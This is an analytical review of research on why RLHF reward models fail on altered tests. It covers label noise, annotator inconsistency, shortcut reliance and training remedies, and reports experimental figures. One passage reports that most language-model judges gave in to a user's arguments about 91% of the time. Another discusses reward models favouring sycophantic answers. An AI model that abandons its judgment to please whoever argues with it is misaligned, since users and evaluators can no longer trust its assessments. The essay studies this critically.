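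Errors are probably most common in pairs that people find close. Oprea and Bâra argue that the two answers in many Anthropic HH pairs differ only subtly, with the preferred one slightly better in a way the data don't record. But they don't break down the errors by how strongly people preferred one answer, so this remains an expectation.

A model can judge many ordinary pairs correctly by rejecting a plainly worse answer, but Contrast Instructions contains few such answers. Some of the drop in accuracy from 75.6% to 53.6% may come from this lack of easy pairs, which could lower accuracy even if the prompt had no effect.

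Close pairs could also explain part of the drop in accuracy from paraphrasing, because small changes in the scores can reverse only narrow leads. Suppose paraphrasing shifts the difference between two scores by a normally distributed amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point. A lead of 3 points then has about a 0.1% chance of reversing, compared with 42% for a lead of 0.2 points.

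Suppose a reward model ranks 86 of 100 pairs correctly. In 50 pairs, it scores the better response 3 points higher. In the other 50, the scores differ by only 0.2 points, and the model ranks 36 pairs correctly and 14 incorrectly. Paraphrasing reverses the ranking in about 15 of those 36 pairs and about 6 of the 14. Accuracy falls from 86% to about 77%, even though the model still favours the same qualities.

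This is close to the drop from 86% to 74% that seven reward models showed on reWordBench's paraphrases. But the result depends heavily on the model's accuracy on the close pairs. If the model had been right on only 28 of those 50 pairs, gains and losses would nearly have balanced, and accuracy would have fallen by only 2 or 3 points. To test the explanation, researchers would need to publish the size of each lead before paraphrasing and whether the pick was right.

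### Matching the causes to the failures

The causes differ in which altered tests they affect and in how much evidence supports them.

| Cause | When the prompt changes | When only the wording changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Added constant for each prompt** | Can lower instruction consistency | No effect on rankings | Proved as a possibility, but newer models largely avoid the failure |
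| **General quality outweighs fit to the prompt** | Lowers response consistency | Little effect | Good for small models, mixed for newer ones |
| **Shortcuts** | Stop helping when both answers have them | Mislead if the alteration moves the clue | Strong for layout and code comments |
| **Reliance on exact words** | Possible effect | Lowers accuracy on paraphrases | Strong for implicit models, conjecture for explicit ones |
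| **Easy pairs and narrow leads** | Altered test has fewer easy pairs | Small score changes reverse narrow leads | Plausible, but nobody has measured the share |

One further calculation would help to separate the causes of failure on swapped prompts. For the two prompts and two answers in a Contrast Instructions item, define

match = r(x_A, y_A) + r(x_B, y_B) − r(x_A, y_B) − r(x_B, y_A).

Adding a constant to every score under one prompt doesn't change the match, and neither does adding a constant to one answer's scores under both prompts. The match measures only how much higher the model scores the right combinations of prompt and answer than the wrong ones. In the invented scores for the colour questions, the model scored the wrong answer to the subtractive question above the right one, 1.5 to 1.2. But its match is 1.2 + 0.9 − 1.5 − 0.4, or 0.2, so it scored the right combinations slightly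 higher overall.

The published averages of 53.6% and 49.4% are compatible with two explanations. If the match is positive on most items, the 2023 reward models connected answers to prompts but gave too much weight to general quality and to prompt-level constants. If it is positive on only half, they did not connect answers to prompts at all. Shen and colleagues' data and code are public, so researchers could calculate the match for those models and newer ones.

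## Whether human labels are a sound reference

The explanations so far place the problem in the reward model or its training, but the labels could also contribute. A benchmark's human score often comes from researchers who judge 100 items carefully, whereas training labels usually come from paid workers or website users, who may spend far less time on each pair. On Contrast Instructions, three of the paper's authors supplied the human score, while the reward models learned from other people's rankings. A model could therefore match its own annotators perfectly and still score below the researchers.

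A model can fail because its training labels differ from what careful people would choose (a label failure) or because it learns the wrong rule from sound labels (a learning failure). One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the model would still fail if careful people relabelled the same training pairs.

### Switched answers that people don't notice

In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), Wenbin Wu of the University of Cambridge (not the Wu of reWordBench) tested how firmly annotators hold their preferences. The test draws on research into "choice blindness", in which people often fail to notice that an experimenter has swapped the option they chose, such as a photograph of a face, for the one they rejected.

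Wu recruited 50 people online. Each read 20 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic HH and picked the one they preferred. For half of the pairs, the next page showed the chosen answer again and asked for a reason, but in four cases per person it showed the other answer and presented it as the person's choice.

Participants pointed out the switch in 18 of 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 never did. One participant picked an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, in which Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

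In the other 91% of cases, Wu also checked which answer each written reason fitted. The reason fitted the switched answer in 42 cases (21% of all cases) and the original answer in 69 (34.5%). The people in those 69 cases had probably not changed their minds. The remaining 71 reasons were too vague to match to either answer.

The switch also came after the website had recorded the original preference, so none of the 200 switches would have put a wrong label into a dataset. The experiment shows that people remember unfamiliar text poorly, or go along with what a website tells them. To show that the original choices were arbitrary, Wu would need to ask the same people about the same pairs again, which the paper leaves to future work.

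Participants agreed with the dataset's own labels on only 56.1% of pairs (margin of error about 3 points), a less prominent result that casts more doubt on the labels. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the original annotators about 63% of the time. In the simple noise model, 63% agreement means that each side is wrong on about a quarter of pairs. Wu puts the baseline noise at 10% to 15%, but that would produce agreement of 75% to 82%. A reward model that scores 62% on Anthropic HH, as one Skywork-Reward-V2 model did on a different sample, may therefore predict the dataset's labels as well as another person would.

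Using language models as annotators brings other problems. Wu tested 15 of them as judges, and nine almost always objected when falsely told that they had preferred the other answer. But when the experimenter named their choice correctly and then argued for the other answer, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time. Few labelling projects argue with their judges, so this result is more relevant to conversations than to labelling.

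### Reward models trained on wrong labels

Wu then trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on Anthropic HH after swapping the chosen and rejected labels on a random share of the training pairs. Wu left the test labels unchanged. The accuracy and ranking figures below are for the smaller model.

| Training labels swapped | Accuracy lost (points) | Rankings that differ from the unswapped model's | Correlation between score and length |
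|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | – | 0.16 |
| **10%** | 0.9 | 11% | 0.22 |
| **20%** | 2.5 | – | 0.22 |
| **30%** | 4.5 | 20% | 0.29 |
| **50%** | 17.4 | 44% | 0.15 |

Wu also measured the reward signal, which is how much higher the chosen answer scores than the rejected one on average. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved this lead in the smaller model, and swapping 32.6% halved it in the larger one. At 16.3%, the smaller model had lost only about 2 points of accuracy.

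The Bradley-Terry formula explains why the lead shrinks so much faster than accuracy. Suppose 80% of labels favour the better of two kinds of answer. Swapping a random share s of all labels changes that figure to

0.5 + (0.8 − 0.5) × (1 − 2s).

When 30% of labels are swapped, 62% of all labels still favour the better kind, so a model trained on enough data still ranks it first. But the score difference that best fits the labels falls from 1.39 to 0.49. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so it can stay high until the share of swapped labels approaches 50%.

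Wu's argument that standard tests miss the damage from swapped labels is only partly right. The abstract describes accuracy as "virtually unchanged" while the signal halves, but the smaller model's accuracy fell 4.5 points from about 67% without swaps, which removed about a quarter of its lead over guessing. Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. The model trained with 50% swapped labels did no better than a random pick, but its accuracy had also fallen to chance, so a standard test would have shown the damage.

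The paper also reports that the correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 to 0.39 as the labels turned to noise, but these figures use different measures. The 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and the 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which compares only their rank order. The Pearson correlation rose to 0.29 with 30% of the labels swapped and fell to 0.15 with 50% swapped.

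The rise to 0.29 still suggests that a model relies more on length as its labels get worse. If so, bad labels can produce what looks like a learning failure. But when 50% of the labels are swapped, they carry no information about length or anything else, so any remaining preference for length must come from the starting model or the training process.

Real annotators should make more mistakes on close pairs than on clear ones, and Wu's results suggest that those mistakes do the most harm. Swapping the labels on the closest 30% of pairs changed 40% of the smaller model's rankings, while swapping the clearest 30% changed 23%. The labels on close pairs also seem to contain real information, because reversing random labels should have made little difference.

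Software bugs can also corrupt labels. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. It took months before someone reading through the data found it. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, tested random labels on a larger model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama. They trained it on HelpSteer2, in which annotators rate the difference between two answers on a seven-level scale, from significantly worse to significantly better. Their training method uses all seven levels instead of only which answer is better. They then replaced some of the labels with levels drawn at random.

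| Labels replaced at random | RewardBench average | RewardBench, Chat | RewardBench, Chat Hard | RM-Bench, hard comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 84.3% | 94.1% | 72.8% | 41.8% |
| **25%** | 80.4% | 93.0% | 67.8% | 43.0% |
| **50%** | 75.7% | 89.4% | 63.6% | 34.6% |
| **75%** | 72.2% | 87.2% | 54.8% | 40.5% |
| **100%** | 53.2% | 54.2% | 44.1% | 37.1% |

The model kept three quarters of its lead over guessing on RewardBench when half of its labels were replaced at random. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because three of the seven levels point the right way, three point the wrong way and one is a tie. Replacing half the labels therefore reverses only about 21% of them, and it affects the balance of votes about as much as reversing 25% and leaving the rest unchanged.

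Afsharrad and colleagues also moved labels up or down by one level, and the model scored 84.6% on RewardBench even when they moved every label. A one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it, so the labels keep most of their information about which response was preferred.

Random errors did more harm on difficult pairs. Replacing half the labels lowered the model's score by about 5 points on ordinary chat and 9 on Chat Hard. A developer who tested only on ordinary chat could easily underestimate the effect of careless annotation.

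The RM-Bench results are the most useful for separating the two kinds of failure. In its hard comparisons, the wrong answer is longer or better formatted than the right one, and the model scored below chance on them even with no added noise. The exact score is uncertain because the paper's main results give 48.7% for the same method, but that is also below chance. Replacing a quarter of the labels made no clear difference. Random annotator errors are therefore unlikely to be the main reason reward models favor style over correctness.

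A bias that most annotators share could make human labels an unsound reference. If annotators tend to choose structured answers, as the Skywork training pairs suggest, collecting more labels from the same people will not average out that tendency.

### Preferences made up on the spot

*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some labels don't record a preference. It draws on sixty years of survey research, in which people often answered questions they had no opinion about and gave different answers when the wording changed.

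One classification sorts human labels into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no real view. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a misread question. A genuine preference should stay the same when the researcher repeats or rewords the question.

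Ghafouri and colleagues take their examples from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers from 1 to 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which looks like a non-attitude. Another person's two ratings of the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model differed by 33 points. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that this person saw the answer as balanced one time and evasive the other.

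Researchers classified 44 cases in which a person had given the same prompt and answer ratings at least 15 points apart. They judged 57% to be non-attitudes and 32% constructed preferences, and found only one genuine preference. But they had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so we can't infer from the percentages what share of all labels is unreliable.

The paper's main text reports inconsistent ratings for about 20% of similar pairs in PRISM, but an appendix reports 55% at the same similarity threshold. The higher figure may include different answers to the same prompt, which a person could reasonably rate differently.

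Rewording also changed some ratings. In *PluriHarms*, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests they considered equivalent. The same person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The rate ranged from 5% for a pair asking a harmless question about executives to 24% for a pair about sabotaging a reactor. One person rated the two reactor requests 100 and 0, although their average ratings, 80 and 65, were both on the harmful side of the scale.

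In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested with human participants whether a researcher can bring the preferences people express closer to the formula that a training method assumes. Wu cites this work as evidence that simple changes in wording or display shift annotators' choices.

### The 18.6% figure

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They split the *PluriHarms* raters into halves by consistency, then repeatedly drew five raters at a time and checked whether most of them rated a prompt above 50 out of 100.

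The paper's appendix gives a lower figure than the published 18.6%. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 *PluriHarms* prompts (about 11%) when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and for 11 prompts when only the less consistent half did. The published figure seems to come from adding the two results, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

Removing the consistent raters changed 7% of verdicts, so replacing either half of a panel evidently changes some verdicts. Only the excess over that 7%, which is six prompts, might be due to inconsistency.

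The measure of inconsistency is also questionable, because it may penalise people for noticing differences between prompts on the same topic. It divides the spread of a person's ratings on each topic, such as privacy, by the spread expected for random sets of that person's ratings. Suppose one prompt asks what a privacy law covers and another asks how to find a stranger's home address. Someone who rates them 5 and 95 is making a sensible distinction, but the wide spread counts as inconsistency.

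The choice of prompts makes reversals more likely. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) deliberately favoured borderline cases, aiming for 64% of prompts to fall in the middle three of eleven harm levels. When the average rating is close to 50, a small change in the panel can easily change the verdict. The raters also judged prompts, not pairs of answers. Someone who uses a 100-point scale loosely may still reliably pick the better of two answers.

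### Differences in taste

Li and colleagues instead treat disagreement in the same ratings as a sign that people hold different values. They report that more educated raters and those with less experience of online abuse gave lower harm ratings on average. But personal traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Much of the remaining disagreement could be noise, or could reflect values the questionnaire missed.

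Asking annotators to label the same items twice would help show why they disagree. If two annotators disagree but each repeats the original choice a week later, they probably differ in taste. If each often contradicts the original choice, the labels contain errors or answers given without a real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling job. Repeating items would not catch an annotator who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting".

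When people want different things and the prompt doesn't specify which, a reward model has to contradict some of them, so the contradiction doesn't show that the model failed to learn.

*RMGAP* avoids this problem because each of its prompts asks for the style of one particular answer. Its 1,097 items cover chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and each has four answers with different style profiles. A profile sets each of five qualities (formality, conciseness, technical level, objectivity and structure) at one of five levels. Any two profiles must differ by at least eight levels in total. For example, one answer could be very formal and terse and another very casual and verbose, with the other three qualities the same.

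Each answer's prompt also has two paraphrases, which makes 12 prompts per item. A reward model should rank a different answer first when the requested style changes, but its ranking should stay the same when only the wording of the prompt changes.

The best conventional reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, ranked the right answer first among the four in 49.2% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. It was right in 70% of pairwise comparisons. If its three comparisons per prompt were independent, it would get all three right only 34% of the time, so its errors must cluster on certain prompts. It gave the same full ranking under all three wordings in 58% of cases, a strict standard because even swapping third and fourth place counts as a change.

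These results may not be a learning failure, even though the prompt states what the user wants. *RMGAP* has no human score, and much larger language models did no better. One with 235 billion parameters was right in 69.8% of pairwise comparisons. On Contrast Instructions, GPT-4 and people with search tools both matched about 96% of the labels, which shows that the labels could be worked out. Nobody has shown that for *RMGAP*, so more than one answer may suit some of its requests.

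### What bad labels can't explain

Differences in taste can't explain the results on Contrast Instructions. "Red, green and blue" is a wrong answer to a question about the subtractive primary colours, whatever style the reader prefers. People were right about four times in five, even without looking anything up. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves recommend using obviously wrong or off-topic answers as a baseline, on the grounds that any attentive annotator should agree about them.

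Random errors in the training labels can't explain the results either. The models that Shen and colleagues trained scored 75.6% on clean pairs and 53.6% on response consistency. Labels noisy enough to bring response consistency that close to chance should also have sharply lowered accuracy on clean pairs, as they did in Wu's experiment.

The training data may still cause this failure, because its pairs rarely include an answer that belongs to a different prompt. Even careful relabeling of every pair would not fix this, so it is a learning failure in the sense used here, although training on different pairs might.

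Whether the labels in other benchmarks are a sound reference depends largely on how the researchers decided which answer is right. Malik and colleagues distinguish tests with known true answers from tests that measure preferences. *Diffusion Reward Models* describes JudgeBench as 620 pairs of answers from two language models, labeled by correctness, which puts it in the first group. PPE has a part of each kind. Its preference labels are users' votes, and its correctness labels, according to Liu and colleagues, come from questions with known answers.

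Some benchmark labels are wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists 15 suspect items in RewardBench's chat category. RewardBench built such items by pairing answers from a strong and a weak chatbot, labelling the strong one's answer as preferred, and having people check the ranking. In one item, the "preferred" answer corrects a faulty transcript but adds new errors, while the "rejected" answer is a clean rewrite, so a reward model that judges the pair correctly is marked wrong.

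Having people check the labels doesn't always show how good they are. The double-blind check in *LegalRewardBench* covered only about 67 pairs, so its 80% agreement rate has a margin of error of around 10 points. Lawyers can also reasonably disagree about which of two long answers is better.

The table applies these points to the main tests.

| Test | What decides the right answer | What a low score shows |
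|---|---|---|
| **Contrast Instructions** | Which prompt the answer belongs to | A learning failure, at least in the small models of 2023 |
| **reWordBench, swapped mathematics layouts** | Whether the solution is correct | A learning failure, if accuracy falls when only the layout changes |
| **RM-Bench, hard comparisons** | An error in the longer or better formatted answer | Reliance on style, which could come from biased training labels |
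| **JudgeBench and PPE's correctness pairs** | A known answer | Weak judgment of facts or logic, but not necessarily a fault in preference learning |
| ***RMGAP*** | A style that the prompt asks for | Possibly a learning failure, but people may not recover the labels either |
| ***Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, jargon pairs** | The majority of three people | A real difference from people, with training labels as one possible source |
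| **PPE's preference pairs** | One user's vote | Too little to separate errors from differences in taste |
| ***PluriHarms*** | Nothing, since it records opinions | No evidence of a learning failure |

The best reward model gets 93.5% of RM-Bench's hard comparisons right, so the labels are clearly recoverable and can't explain why other models score below chance. It is harder to say whether annotators taught those models to prefer elaborate answers. The developers of the best models selected and checked their training pairs more carefully, but they also used far more of them. To separate the two effects, researchers could have careful people relabel an existing training set, retrain the same model on it and repeat the test.

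## Training methods that narrow the gap and their effect on chatbots

Relabelling a training set by hand is expensive, so most published remedies keep the original labels and instead change the training pairs, the loss or the way the model calculates its scores. All of the methods described here improved results on at least some altered tests, but most of the gains were only a few points, and several came with lower clean accuracy. A few teams also used the improved reward models to train chatbots or select their answers. The improved models mostly gave better results, but these experiments were small or relied on language models as judges.

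### Synonyms and averaged scores

Shen and colleagues proposed two remedies along with Contrast Instructions, and designed both to work without knowledge of the test's format.

ConvexDA changes the training data. A program makes five versions of each preference pair by replacing words in the answers with synonyms. Training on all five would take more computing, so the program keeps only one. It turns each version into an embedding of 768 numbers, compresses these to two, and treats the versions as points on a plane. It then picks a point at a corner of the smallest convex shape that encloses them all, and the reward model trains on that version instead of the original. Corner points tend to be the versions that differ most from the rest. (The compression matters because, in 768 dimensions, almost any handful of points would all be corners.)

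RewardFusion changes only the scoring. When the reward model scores an answer, a program searches the training data for combinations of prompt and answer with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the new one. The final score is the average over the new answer and these neighbours, weighted by similarity. Suppose an answer scores 1.0 and has two neighbours, each with a similarity of 0.96, that score 1.6 and 1.9. The fused score is

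(1.0 + 0.96 × 1.6 + 0.96 × 1.9) / (1 + 0.96 + 0.96) = 1.49.

Averaging should cancel some of the error in any single score, as long as the neighbours' correct scores are similar. Contrast Instructions contains many similar texts whose correct scores differ, so a much lower threshold could easily make the averaged scores less accurate.

The table shows averages over the four datasets. The row for contrast items refers to a third method, which trains on the test's format.

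| | Clean accuracy | Response consistency | Instruction consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard training** | 75.6% | 53.6% | 49.4% |
| **RewardFusion** | 75.7% | 55.6% | 53.2% |
| **ConvexDA** | 75.8% | 56.5% | 53.7% |
| **ConvexDA and RewardFusion** | 75.9% | 57.3% | 54.1% |
| **Training on contrast items** | 76.6% | 64.2% | 62.9% |
| **People without tools** | – | 82.8% | 81.7% |

ConvexDA and RewardFusion together did not reduce clean accuracy, but they closed only 3.7 points of the 29-point gap in response consistency and 4.7 points of the 32-point gap in instruction consistency.

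### Practice on contrast items

For the third method, the team added training items in the Contrast Instructions format, built from each dataset's training split. Response consistency rose by 10.6 points (the paper reports 11.2, which doesn't match its own scores) and instruction consistency by 13.5. Shen and colleagues call these improvements "unfair" because the model had been trained on the kind of item that the test contains.

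The comparison isn't a fair test of which method is better, but it helps locate the cause of the failure. Adding training pairs in which one answer came from another prompt raised both scores well above chance without any new human labels, so the lack of such pairs in ordinary training data must explain part of the problem. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the models still scored about 19 points below people after this training, and GPT-4 had scored about 96% without it.

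Accuracy on the clean test rose by only one point, so a developer who relied on that test would have concluded that the extra items made almost no difference.

### A penalty for scoring paraphrases differently

Wu and colleagues changed the loss. Their reward model learns to predict a human rating s for each answer y. They had a language model, Llama-3-70B, write a paraphrase ỹ of every answer, and then trained the reward model to minimise

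loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

The first term is the ordinary error. The second penalises any difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase, weighted by α, which is usually 10. If the human rating is 3 and the model scores the answer 3 and the paraphrase 2, the ordinary error is zero but the penalty is 10. If the model scored both 2.5, the total loss would be only 0.25. The model therefore learns to score the two alike, even if both scores become slightly less accurate. A model that gave every answer the same score would also avoid the penalty, so too large an α could lead the model to give similar scores to answers that differ in quality.

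They compared the penalty with a simpler method that adds the paraphrases to the training data with the same ratings. The table shows how many percentage points each method changed accuracy on RewardBench and reWordBench, relative to standard training.

| Category | Penalty, clean | Penalty, altered | Extra examples, clean | Extra examples, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chat** | −3.1 | +4.3 | −0.6 | +2.5 |
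| **Chat Hard** | −4.2 | +3.6 | −3.1 | +0.5 |
| **Safety** | −5.7 | −2.2 | −4.8 | −2.7 |
| **Reasoning** | −1.7 | +3.2 | −1.4 | +1.1 |

The penalty roughly halved the drop in accuracy on Chat Hard, from 16.6 points to 8.7, which is the paper's main result. But more than half of that improvement came from a fall in clean accuracy, from 70.6% to 66.4%. Accuracy on the altered pairs rose only from 54.1% to 57.7%. In the Safety category, the drop shrank from 9.2 points to 5.8 even though the model got worse on both the clean and the altered pairs. The drop alone is therefore a poor measure of success, because a model can reduce it by doing worse on the clean pairs.

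Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on altered pairs is a better guide to real quality than clean RewardBench scores, which may reflect overfitting. The argument is convincing for the mathematics items, where layout reveals the answer, but less so for ciphers, which few users would type.

The penalty also helped with alterations that the model had never seen in training, such as a prompt preceded by text to ignore, and sometimes helped more with these than with paraphrases. In Chat Hard, the drop from paraphrasing hardly changed (6.6 points to 6.4), while the drop from all other alterations shrank from 17.1 points to 8.9. One possible reason is that training paraphrased only the answers, while the test also paraphrases the prompt. The team had tried paraphrasing prompts in training, but this worked less well.

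### Rewriting rejected answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove reward models' preferences for particular features, such as jargon, by adding training pairs that penalize those features. They took pairs from the Skywork training data in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it, keeping the original chosen answer as the preferred one. They then trained existing reward models further on these new pairs, mixed with ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena to keep the data from becoming too unusual.

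On average, the reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while their RewardBench scores hardly changed. The change in disagreement varied widely between features.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (points) |
|---|---|
| **Vagueness** | −22.8 |
| **Jargon** | −17.1 |
| **Length** | −3.4 |
| **Sycophancy** | +3.8 (40.6% to 44.4%) |
| **Structure** | +4.7 (12.6% to 17.3%) |

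The new pairs penalise the feature whatever the question. This works for jargon, which people mostly rejected, but not for structure, which they mostly preferred. Beforehand, the reward models favoured structured and sycophantic answers no more than people did, so training them to penalise both moved their scores further from people's preferences, which the team describes as overcorrection.

The gains on jargon and vagueness may also come from a blanket penalty on both rather than better judgment. To learn when a technical term suits the reader, a reward model would also need training pairs in which people prefer the version with jargon.

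### More weight on the prompt

The method of Lu and colleagues uses their program for reconstructing the prompt from the answer. Write s for the reconstruction error, which is low when an answer closely reflects its prompt. They add the difference between the two errors to the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) + k (s_chosen − s_rejected)).

If the chosen answer reflects the prompt better, the added term is negative, and the model must give that answer a larger lead to reach the same loss. A lead of 1 point normally gives a loss of 0.31, but an added term of −1 raises the loss to 0.69, as if the two answers had tied. If the chosen answer reflects the prompt less well, the added term is positive and the model learns less from the pair. In theory, the finished score equals the ordinary score minus k times the error.

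The table shows the clean RewardBench accuracy of their 9-billion-parameter model.

| Category | Ordinary training | With the prompt term |
|---|---|---|
| **Chat** | 96.4% | 94.7% |
| **Chat Hard** | 63.4% | 68.9% |
| **Safety** | 89.7% | 88.2% |
| **Reasoning** | 82.9% | 89.9% |
| **All pairs** | 83.2% | 86.8% |

This method improved clean accuracy overall, with small losses on Chat and Safety. A plausible explanation for the Safety loss is that the best answer to a dangerous request is a refusal, which reflects the prompt less closely than a harmful answer would. Lu and colleagues switch the added term off when the chosen answer has a much larger error than the rejected one. This solves only part of the problem, because accuracy on Safety still fell by 4 points in a smaller model with 2 billion parameters. RRM, an earlier method that adds generated pairs to weaken shortcuts, did slightly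 better overall on the smaller model (75.5% versus 74.5%) but lost 14 points on Safety.

The 9-billion-parameter model also improved on rewritten answers. It was better at telling on-topic answers from drifting ones, and it was nearly indifferent to length. When two versions of an answer differed mainly in length, it chose the shorter one 48.0% of the time, compared with 24.6% for the ordinary model.

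The paper sets k at 64,000 and the cutoff for switching off the term at an error difference of 0.005. Their product is 320 points, which would far outweigh an ordinary lead of a few points, so anyone repeating the experiment should check the units.

### Failure cases from the reward model itself

The methods described so far require someone to decide in advance what to alter. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a method that uses the reward model to find its own mistakes.

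They start with a language model trained to write answers like the preferred ones. At each step, a program looks at the model's most likely next words and picks one that lowers the reward model's score, with an extra term meant to keep the text fluent. This should produce a good answer that the reward model scores badly. A second language model, trained on reversed preferences, writes bad answers that the reward model scores highly. (The printed formula for the good answers seems to have a sign error, since it would favour unlikely words.)

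The program does this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently, and is supposed to keep only the answers that reverse a ranking. It adds those answers to the training data with the intended labels, and the team then trains a new reward model from scratch. Both published datasets grew by exactly 10%, or two new pairs for each pair selected, so the program seems to have kept every answer, whether or not it reversed a ranking.

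The team tested the method on Anthropic HH and on BeaverTails, a set of preferences about safety. Clean accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic HH and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs from each, these drops amount to about three and nine pairs, and chance could explain both.

The altered tests padded the answers, repeated harmful phrases, or misspelled or capitalized harmful words. On average, REFORM models lost less accuracy than ordinary ones, though they did slightly worse when harmful words were capitalized. They also lost less accuracy than RRM models, which needed about seven times as much training data. But Pathmanathan and Huang present these results as charts without exact figures, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

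The method depends on the generated answers being as good or bad as intended. If steering a good answer towards a low score makes it worse, the low score is correct and the new label trains the reward model to make an error. The team had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 judge whether the answers kept their intended quality, and suggests an extra round of human labelling to make the data more reliable.

### Chatbots trained with more consistent reward models

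Several of these teams also looked at whether their reward models led to better chatbot answers. Shen and colleagues trained two chatbots from LLaMA-7B by reinforcement learning on StackExchange questions, one with the standard reward model and one with a more consistent version. People judged the answers to 500 test questions for relevance, usefulness and factuality. On each criterion, no counted as 0%, partly or unsure as 50%, and yes as 100%. GPT-4 also graded both chatbots on MT-Bench questions, from 1 to 10.

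| | Standard reward model | More consistent reward model |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevance** | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| **Usefulness** | 50.9% | 57.8% |
| **Factuality** | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| **MT-Bench, one turn** | 3.44 | 3.89 |
| **MT-Bench, several turns** | 2.39 | 3.18 |

The rise in usefulness was statistically significant, but relevance and factuality barely changed. In one example, a user asks whether "lemonade" is countable. The chatbot with the standard reward model replies that nobody can refer to a single glass of it, then adds that people usually order "a lemonade" in a restaurant. The other chatbot explains that the word is usually uncountable but can mean a glass of lemonade.

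Relevance did not improve, even though Contrast Instructions tests whether a reward model can match answers to questions. But both chatbots almost always stayed on topic. A chatbot in training seldom answers a prompt other than the one it was given, so the reward model rarely has to reject such an answer. The gain in usefulness probably did not come from better protection against answers to the wrong question.

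Higher clean accuracy probably doesn't explain the chatbot's improvement. According to the paper's main text, the more consistent reward model was trained on contrast items. On StackExchange, that training raised response consistency from 50.1% to 60.9% but clean accuracy only from 67.3% to 67.9%. According to an appendix, however, the second chatbot used a reward model trained with ConvexDA, which had a much smaller effect on consistency. These accounts conflict, so it is unclear which training method produced the better chatbot.

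The team also trained only one chatbot with each reward model. Two reinforcement learning runs with the same reward model can produce chatbots of different quality, and the significance test for usefulness doesn't account for this. Repeating each run several times would show whether the difference in usefulness is larger than the variation between runs.

### Selecting answers with more robust reward models

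Wu and colleagues tested their penalty in two ways. First, a chatbot wrote 64 answers to each prompt and the reward model picked one. Second, the team trained the chatbot further on answers picked this way. Llama-3-70B then compared the results with those from a reward model without the penalty. The penalised model won in every setting, with win rates of up to 59%, and controlling for answer length didn't change the overall result.

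With about 3,000 prompts in each comparison, a 59% win rate is too high to be luck. The penalised reward model achieved it despite having lower clean accuracy in all four RewardBench categories. Choosing by clean accuracy would therefore have favoured the other reward model, whose selected answers the judge preferred less often. But the judge was the same language model that had written the training paraphrases, and no people compared the answers. If the reward model had come to favour some of the same features as the judge, the win rate would overstate the improvement.

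The other results are weaker. Lu and colleagues used their reward models to pick the best of eight answers and compared the picks with GPT-4's answers. With the new model, the length-corrected win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%, which could be chance. The uncorrected win rate was 40.99% for both reward models, although the new model's picks were about 3% shorter. Pathmanathan and Huang found that chatbots trained with REFORM gave slightly less harmful answers, as judged by Gemini, and wrote about as fluently as before. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained no chatbots and acknowledge that RewardBench is only a coarse measure of practical value.

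### A correlation of −0.881

Zang and colleagues appear to offer the strongest evidence that robustness matters for training. From their audit of the RM-Bench chat pairs, they chose five reward models that had lost little confidence when the pairs were altered and five that had lost a lot. They used each reward model to train two chatbots from the same version of Llama3-8B, one on clean prompts and the other on altered prompts with instructions that led it to write answers in the altered styles. GPT-5 then compared the two chatbots' answers under instructions to ignore style and judge only logic, accuracy and depth.

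Reward models that had lost more confidence in the audit generally produced altered-text chatbots that beat their clean-text chatbots less often. The rank correlation was −0.881, where −1 means the two rankings are exactly opposite.

The choice of reward models makes this figure look more impressive than it is. Suppose the five robust models all did better than the five fragile ones, but in random order within each group. The correlation would still average about −0.76. Models from the middle of the range would be a harder test and would probably give a weaker correlation. The exact figure is puzzling too. Without ties, ten models can produce a rank correlation of −0.879 or −0.891, but not −0.881, so either some models tied or the calculation left some out. (Eight models could produce −0.881.)

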